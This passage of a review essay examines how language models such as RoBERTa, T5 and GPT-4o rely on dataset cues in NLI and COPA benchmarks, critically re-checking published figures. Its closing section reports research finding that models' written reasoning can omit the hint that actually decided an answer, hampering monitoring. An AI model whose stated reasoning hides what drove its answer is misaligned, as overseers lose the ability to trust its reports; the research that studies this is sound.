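Kavumba and colleagues also divided the NLI test questions by training RoBERTa with a classification head on the hypotheses alone. This model scored 71.9% on SNLI and 90.1% on MultiNLI. They concluded that both datasets contain more contextless cues than researchers had thought.

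The SNLI score agrees with earlier work. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI together and measured 71.8% on SNLI. On MultiNLI, however, their model scored only 62.0%. Simpler classifiers score lower still, with 53.9% for the one that Gururangan and colleagues trained in 2018 and 54.3% for a similar one by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*

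The 90.1% is almost identical to RoBERTa-large's score when given both sentences. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) reported that score as 90.2% in *RoBERTa*, the paper that introduced the model. If both figures are right, including the premise raises the score by only 0.1 percentage points.

The 90.1% doesn't seem to be a typing error. Prompt-based RoBERTa scored 69.5% on the MultiNLI questions with cues, 38.6% on those without and 66.7% overall, so the questions with cues must make up (66.7 − 38.6) / (69.5 − 38.6), or 91%, of the total. Whatever produced the 90.1% therefore also affected the split of the questions into those with and without cues. The Japanese version also gives 90%, and neither version includes a correction.

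One possible explanation is that the premises were still in the input when the model trained on MultiNLI. The published numbers aren't enough to confirm this, but other researchers could test it by repeating the training, since Kavumba and colleagues released their divided test sets.

If that is what happened, the MultiNLI subset "without cues" consists of the questions that RoBERTa gets wrong even when given all the information, including any that are ambiguous or mislabelled. Another RoBERTa model would naturally do badly on them, so the 30.9-point gap would not be evidence about contextless cues.

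The SNLI result would stand. There, prompt-based RoBERTa scored 82.2% with cues and 67.1% without, which suggests it relied partly on cues. But 67.1% is twice the chance level, so the model must have used much other information too. The HANS results would also stand, because they don't depend on this division.

### Word overlap before and after training

Kavumba and colleagues called their paper the first investigation of cues in prompt-based models. Among the papers discussed here, it is the first to examine contextless cues and COPA in these models, but not the first to examine word overlap. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues had already tested the same model on HANS with the same kind of template in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021), which Kavumba and colleagues don't cite.

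Utama and colleagues also tested RoBERTa before fine-tuning, when it can already fill in the blank, though not very well. The table gives its median accuracy before training and after training on 512 examples per label.

| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Template, no training | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| Template, fine-tuned | 84.3% | 54.8% |
| Template, fine-tuned with a penalty | 82.7% | 60.2% |
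| Classification head, fine-tuned | 81.4% | 52.6% |

Training made the model much better at MultiNLI and worse at HANS. Its accuracy fell below 10% on HANS pairs where the sentences share words but the first does not entail the second. Before training, the model had some ability to ignore overlap and was not just answering "no" more often, because giving the same answer throughout HANS scores 50%. It lost that ability as it saw more examples. Utama and colleagues found the same pattern with SNLI and with a set of question pairs from Quora, each with its own test for overlap.

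They attributed the loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. A small training set limits what a model can learn about a dataset's peculiarities, but it also contains few or no examples where overlap is misleading, so nothing in it preserves the model's ability to handle them. This may be why 48 examples were enough to produce the failure that Kavumba and colleagues found.

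The penalty in the table is their remedy. It discourages the weights from moving far from their pretrained values:

L = α · L_FT + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_FT is the usual penalty for wrong answers, θᵢ is a weight and θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning. The constants α and λ set the balance between the two terms. The remedy recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS but lowered the MultiNLI score by 1.6 points.

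Kavumba and colleagues ended the paper by asking whether some prompts would discourage models from using cues. Kavumba took up this question in a 2023 study of written explanations.

### Changing the premise instead of sorting the questions

A better way to test whether a model uses the premise is to change the premise so that the right answer changes too. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this with RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of the model, in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They trained it conventionally, on all of SNLI and on a related dataset in which an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

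Kavumba and colleagues selected 600 test questions that probably contained cues, because a simpler model or one given only part of the input had answered them correctly. They then rewrote the context by hand. For example, one SNLI hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, she sits on an ox that is carrying her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows and any cue in it now points to the wrong label.

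RoBERTa correctly answered about 73% of the edited SNLI questions and about 75% of those from the other dataset. A model that was given both sentences but only counted words and short phrases scored 16% and 24%. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore treat a high score on partial input only as a warning.

The "but they don't" in their title is too strong. RoBERTa scored 91% on the original SNLI questions but only 42% on those where the edit changed the answer from neutral to entailment. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), a larger study of the same kind, found that models may still rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

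These findings don't conflict with the HANS results, because hypothesis cues and word overlap are different kinds of cue. A model can use the premise while doing little more than checking whether its words recur in the hypothesis.

### Large models without extra training

Most people now prompt language models without changing their weights, which avoids the training that made RoBERTa worse in Utama and colleagues' experiment. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave the HANS questions to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without any examples. GPT-4o scored 82%, compared with 52% for a BERT model they had fine-tuned on MultiNLI. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) put eight SNLI examples in the prompt and measured 88% for GPT-4o and 87% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

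These are averages over both halves of HANS, so they could hide a remaining preference for "yes". But any such preference in GPT-4o must be much weaker than in prompt-based RoBERTa. Even if GPT-4o got every entailed pair right, it must have got at least 64% of the non-entailed pairs right to average 82%, compared with RoBERTa's 7.4%.

Size or newer training may explain part of the improvement. In *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons before it answers, scored only 57.1% on the word-overlap part of HANS. Conventional fine-tuning of small models still produces the old failure. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on HANS examples in which the two sentences share words but the first does not entail the second.

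HANS has been public since 2019, so large models may have seen it in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis avoided this problem in November 2026 by creating new questions from Wikipedia text written after 1 September. Two language models wrote the hypotheses. For 168 questions they imitated MultiNLI, including its cues, and for 148 they followed instructions to avoid the best-known cues. Eight other models, among them GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, scored 98–100% on the imitations and 93–98% on the rest, so they clearly don't need these cues to do the task.

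They can still use them, however. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy survived:

R = 100 · (accuracy after removal − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Every model kept more on the imitations (50–75%) than on the questions without the cues (37–57%). When the researchers instead left only the nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never", all seven models they tested this way kept more on the questions without the cues.

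The comparison has some weaknesses. The questions without the cues have longer hypotheses, and most questions had only one human checker. The researchers also kept only questions where the checkers agreed with the intended label, which probably made the set easier. But the difference in length alone wouldn't explain why the advantage reverses when the cue words disappear.

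## Two training methods meant to reduce reliance on cues: meta-learning (2021) and explanations (2023)

Balanced COPA counters cues by changing the data, but in 2021 Kavumba and colleagues proposed changing the training procedure. They saw reliance on cues "not as a defect of datasets, but as a failure to learn". A model that depends on a cue will fail on questions without it, so a procedure that checks for this failure during training can correct it. They noted that earlier remedies tended to lower scores on easy questions, and they wanted a model that did well on both easy and hard ones.

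### Training in two nested loops

Their method adapts Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a 2017 technique for finding starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps. It needs an ordinary training set and a smaller check set that includes questions on which the cues don't help. Each round has three steps:

1. Starting from the current weights θ, the model takes k ordinary training steps, each on a small random batch of ordinary questions: θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − α∇L(θᵢ₋₁), with θ₀ = θ. Here L is the error and α the step size.
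2. The procedure measures the error of the resulting weights, θₖ, on a random batch from the check set.
3. It returns to θ and adjusts it to reduce that error: θ ← θ − β∇L(θₖ), where β is another step size.

Suppose an ordinary question asks why a woman hummed. The correct answer, "She was in a good mood", contains "a", and the wrong one, "She was nervous", doesn't, so the model may learn to prefer alternatives with "a". The check set asks why a woman trembled, with the same two alternatives. The preference for "a" now causes an error, and the third step counteracts that preference.

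Computing the third step exactly requires tracking how a change in θ affects all k steps that follow, which takes too much memory for a model like RoBERTa. So Kavumba and colleagues used a first-order approximation. They computed the gradient at θₖ and applied it to θ as if it were the gradient at θ.

With this shortcut, the check set also trains the model. In the published algorithm, the k inner steps are temporary, and only gradients from the check set permanently change the weights. The ordinary questions affect training only by determining the weights at which the procedure computes those gradients. A fair comparison would therefore include ordinary fine-tuning on both sets together, which the paper lacks.

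### Results on COPA and Commonsense Explanation

For COPA, the ordinary set had 450 original questions and the check set had 100 balanced ones. The table compares meta-learning with ordinary training on the 500 original questions and with training on all 1,000 questions of Balanced COPA.

| Model | Training | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Ordinary | 90.5% | 83.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | Balanced COPA | 90.0% | 88.1% |
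| RoBERTa-large | Meta-learning | 92.6% | 89.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | Ordinary | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | Balanced COPA | 78.4% | 78.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | Meta-learning | 87.9% | 78.4% |

Meta-learning has the best score in every column, but its lead on the hard questions is tiny. RoBERTa-large got 278 of the 310 right after meta-learning and 273 after balanced training, which averaged about 276 in the 2019 study. The 2021 paper doesn't report variation between runs. Nearly all its COPA scores correspond to whole numbers of questions, which suggests that each comes from a single run.

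Meta-learning's largest gain over balanced training was on the easy questions, where RoBERTa-base got 18 more of the 190 right. That gain is hard to attribute to chance, but it isn't a sign that the model relies less on cues. Less reliance should narrow the gap between easy and hard questions, but RoBERTa-base's gap was 8.7 points after ordinary training, 0.3 after balanced training and 9.5 after meta-learning. By Kavumba and colleagues' measure, meta-learning made RoBERTa-base more accurate but no less reliant on cues. For RoBERTa-large, however, the gap shrank from 6.6 points to 2.9.

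The practical advantage is that 100 balanced questions worked about as well as 1,000. But someone still has to write those 100, and the need for them weakens the claim that the fault lies in learning and not in the data. If "a" predicts the answer throughout the training questions, a model can't learn from its training error that the pattern is accidental, and the balanced questions provide that missing evidence.

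In the other test, Commonsense Explanation, the model must choose which of three reasons explains why a false statement makes no sense. For "He drinks apple", the correct reason is "Apple can not be drunk", and one of the wrong ones is "Apple cannot eat a human". Kavumba and colleagues found strong cues in this test. RoBERTa-base scored 82.1% when given only the three reasons (guessing would give 33.3%) and 87.7% when given the false statement too. RoBERTa-large scored 85.4% from the reasons alone. The most useful word was "not", with a productivity of 72% and a coverage of 47% in the training data. This is unsurprising, since people explaining why something is absurd usually write what cannot happen.

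Nobody had written mirrored questions for this test, so Kavumba and colleagues assembled a check set automatically from 288 hard questions and 288 easy ones. On the hard test questions, meta-learning raised RoBERTa-base's score from 62.1% to 78.6% and RoBERTa-large's from 79.1% to 87.1%. Scores on the easy questions also rose slightly.

These gains are much larger than those on COPA, but the paper doesn't say where the 288 hard questions came from. It defines hard questions only for the test set, which has 449 of them. If the 288 came from there, the models had trained on most of the hard questions in their own test. Full memorisation would have produced a higher score, though. RoBERTa-base would have reached 86% by getting all 288 right and answering the other 161 at its earlier accuracy. Simple memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain the scores, but it may have contributed to them.

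Researchers have continued to combine meta-learning with information about misleading features. *Meta Learning not to Learn* presents RIME, a method for specifying both what a model should learn and what it should not. One of its motivating examples is predicting the course of a disease from scans taken at different hospitals.

### Training models to give reasons

Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler approach in the last of the four studies, *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?* They fine-tuned models to output a written reason along with the label, which they call explanation prompting. The input contains the claim that the premise implies the hypothesis and the question "Is this true and why?" The output has the form "Yes it is entailment because playing soccer is playing a sport", or begins with "No" for the other two labels. Label-only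 training leaves out the reason. The reasons came mainly from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which crowd workers explained every label.

In this format the label comes before the reason. The models generate text from left to right, so the reason can't affect the label. Any benefit must come through training, where learning to produce good reasons may change the weights in ways that also improve the labels.

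The table gives results for three of the six models. T5-3B has 3 billion parameters, T0 has 11 billion and BART-large has 400 million. Because of its size, T0 had to be trained with smaller batches and shorter inputs, so its scores aren't comparable with the other models' scores.

| Test | T5-3B, label only | T5-3B, with reasons | T0, label only | T0, with reasons | BART-large, label only | BART-large, with reasons |
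|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 74.9% | 81.8% | 69.6% | 75.6% | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 58.9% | 72.5% | 53.7% | 60.6% | 44.4% | 57.1% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 57.9% | 74.8% | 55.0% | 59.9% | 46.5% | 59.6% |
| HANS, same words | 94.2% | 94.2% | 97.9% | 95.9% | 85.0% | 90.2% |
| HANS, unbroken string | 46.3% | 30.3% | 20.5% | 37.9% | 27.3% | 63.7% |
| HANS, clause or phrase | 38.6% | 17.1% | 24.3% | 53.9% | 22.4% | 63.8% |
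| SNLI with edited premises | 69.6% | 83.0% | 66.5% | 69.2% | 66.1% | 77.3% |

ANLI consists of NLI questions that people wrote to fool a model, in three rounds against successively stronger models. T5-3B gained 7 to 17 points on it, but the way Kavumba and colleagues used ANLI may have inflated this gain. According to *Adversarial NLI*, people gave reasons for the examples that the model had got wrong. Where a training example had no reason, Kavumba and colleagues shortened the input to "Is this true?". The words "and why?" therefore marked the ANLI examples that had fooled a model, and the label-only models may not have had this clue.

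It's also unclear how much ANLI data the models trained on. The English paper reports using a third of the training data from e-SNLI and ANLI. In a Japanese version with the same scores, *因果的プロンプトによる NLIの敵対的ロバスト性の強化*, Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) report using three quarters of e-SNLI and all of ANLI.

On HANS, explanations greatly improved T0 and BART-large on two of the three subsets but made T5-3B much worse on the same two. The smaller T5 models also got worse. Kavumba and colleagues could not explain the difference. This exception is serious because HANS targets a known cue more directly than any other test in the table.

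The test with edited premises is better evidence for their method. People rewrote the premises of SNLI questions to change the label, much as in Srikanth and Rudinger's study, so cues in the hypothesis are misleading. Kavumba and colleagues repeated the experiment using only 20,000 e-SNLI examples and five wordings of the prompt, which avoids the problem with ANLI. T5-3B's average rose from 71.5% to 83.0% on the edited premises and from 91.7% to 94.5% on ordinary questions.

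The gain on the edited premises is four times as large as the gain on ordinary questions, as one would expect if the reasons had reduced the model's reliance on cues. But the model also had far more errors to correct on the edited premises. Its error rate fell by 40% on those and by 34% on ordinary questions, so the reasons may have made it better at the task in general.

### Do the reasons weaken cues?

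Kavumba and colleagues reported three further experiments as evidence that training with explanations reduces reliance on cues. In one, they hid the premises from T0 and tested it on the hypotheses alone. It scored 63.7% when trained only on labels and 33.1%, almost exactly chance, when trained with explanations. They concluded that training with explanations had not taught it to use cues.

This result is puzzling if the models were trained on hypotheses alone, as in the usual version of the test. The hypotheses still contained the cues, and the model still had to produce the label first, so using the cues would have reduced its training error as before. A model that gave the same label to every question would also score about 33%. The paper doesn't report which labels the model predicted, so the model may simply have learned nothing from the incomplete questions.

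In another experiment, they replaced the reasons in the training data with unrelated text. T0 scored 91.6% with the real reasons and 88.4% with none, but 21% with random characters and 0% with random words. They took this as confirmation that relevant reasons make a model more robust. But a model that had merely lost its cues would score 33% by guessing. A score of 0% suggests that the model no longer produced valid labels.

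Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) ran a gentler version of this test in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They shuffled the e-SNLI reasons so that each example had another example's reason. They also included a label-only copy of every example, which probably kept the model from forgetting how to give a label. Compared with training on labels alone, the shuffled reasons lowered BART-large's accuracy on SNLI by only 0.6 points, while the correct reasons raised it by 1.1. The content of the reasons therefore made a difference of about 1.7 points.

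The last experiment measured the association between words in the hypothesis and words in the output, as pointwise mutual information with negative values set to zero. When the output was only a label, "frowning" had an association of 0.1 with "contradiction". When the output also included a reason, this fell to about 0. Kavumba and colleagues computed these values from the training text rather than from a model's behavior. Adding a reason after each label doesn't change how often "frowning" appears in contradicted hypotheses, so a model could still use the word to predict the label. The value probably fell because the output now contained many other words, and the calculation spread the association across them.

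### Independent tests of explanations

Ross and colleagues also put the label before the reason, and their results are less encouraging. They trained more than 700 models from six pretrained models with 140 to 774 million parameters, using between 1,000 and 100,000 SNLI examples. Reasons made BART and GPT-2 more robust when there were few examples. With more examples, reasons tended to make models worse on questions where the cues mislead, though not BART-large. Both T5 models did worse on HANS at every training set size, which matches what Kavumba and colleagues found for T5.

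Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since Ross and colleagues found that larger models of the same family generally benefited more. But it can't explain the results for BART-base, which got worse on HANS in their experiments with more data and improved on two of the three HANS subsets in the 2023 paper.

When the reason comes first, it can affect the label. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested this order with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. They also planted the cues themselves. For example, they selected 1,000 training examples in which every entailment was in the present tense and no other example was, then tested the model on questions without this pattern. The table shows averages over four planted cues.

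| e-SNLI, GPT-3 | Label only | Reason, then label |
|---|---|---|
| No planted cue | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| Planted cue | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Correlation between answers and cue | 0.49 | 0.18 |

A planted cue lowered accuracy by about 20 points for the label-only model and about 5 for the model with reasons. This is stronger evidence than any in the 2023 paper, because Ludan and colleagues knew what the cue was and could measure how closely the answers followed it. The benefit was smaller on a test of which of two sentences makes more sense, where the drop shrank only from 5.1 to 3.9 points. Unlike the planted cue, real cues seldom match a label perfectly. Where there was no cue, writing reasons lowered accuracy on three of the four tests.

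Even when a model writes its reason before its label, the reason may depend on a cue. In *Enhancing adversarial robustness in Natural Language Inference using explanations*, Koulakos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024) found that a BERT classifier could identify the label from e-SNLI's human-written reasons alone 97.5% of the time. Once a model starts to write "cannot be … at the same time", the label is in effect already contradiction, and a word in the hypothesis may have prompted that phrase.

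They then had one model write a reason and another predict the label from that reason alone. This lowered accuracy from 90.1% to at most 88.0%. It protected modestly against attacks that replace words with near-synonyms. In one setting, attacks on the hypothesis succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 88% without reasons.

Researchers can also put reasons in a large model's prompt, without fine-tuning. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave five models eight examples each and tested them mainly on adversarial questions. Human-written reasons raised the average score of only two of the five. Reasons that GPT-3.5 wrote after seeing a few human ones raised the average score of all five, by 3 to 7 points. The human reasons often led models to copy the premise and hypothesis instead of explaining their answers.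 When He and colleagues attached reasons to the wrong examples, GPT-3.5 did worse than with no reasons, so the content of the reasons mattered here too.

Honda and Oka repeated this with newer models. With reasons in the prompt, GPT-4o gained 3 to 5 points on the three rounds of ANLI but fell from 88.1% to 86.4% on HANS, a change within the variation between runs. When each example came with a reason for every possible label, including the wrong ones, its ANLI scores were 6 to 7 points higher than with no reasons, and its HANS score rose to 88.9%. These experiments used only eight examples in a prompt, so they can't show whether reasons stop a model from learning cues from thousands of training examples.

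### Cues that written reasoning leaves out

In the 2023 study, crowd workers rated T0's explanations as about as good as human ones or better. T0 wrote them after choosing the label, so the ratings are weak evidence of how it chose. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, but their written reasoning may still omit what decided the answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a question to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one direct. If a model takes the direct route, its reasoning can look plausible and agree with the answer without having produced it. A reader who only checks whether the reasoning mentions a cue would miss this.

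Researchers can test for it by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark about which answer the user favours, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier work on the problem. One study found that QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but it used only hints about the user's opinion and one test of academic knowledge. Another found that models can appear faithful while leaving key factors out of their reasoning, and that some model families are much easier to monitor than others.
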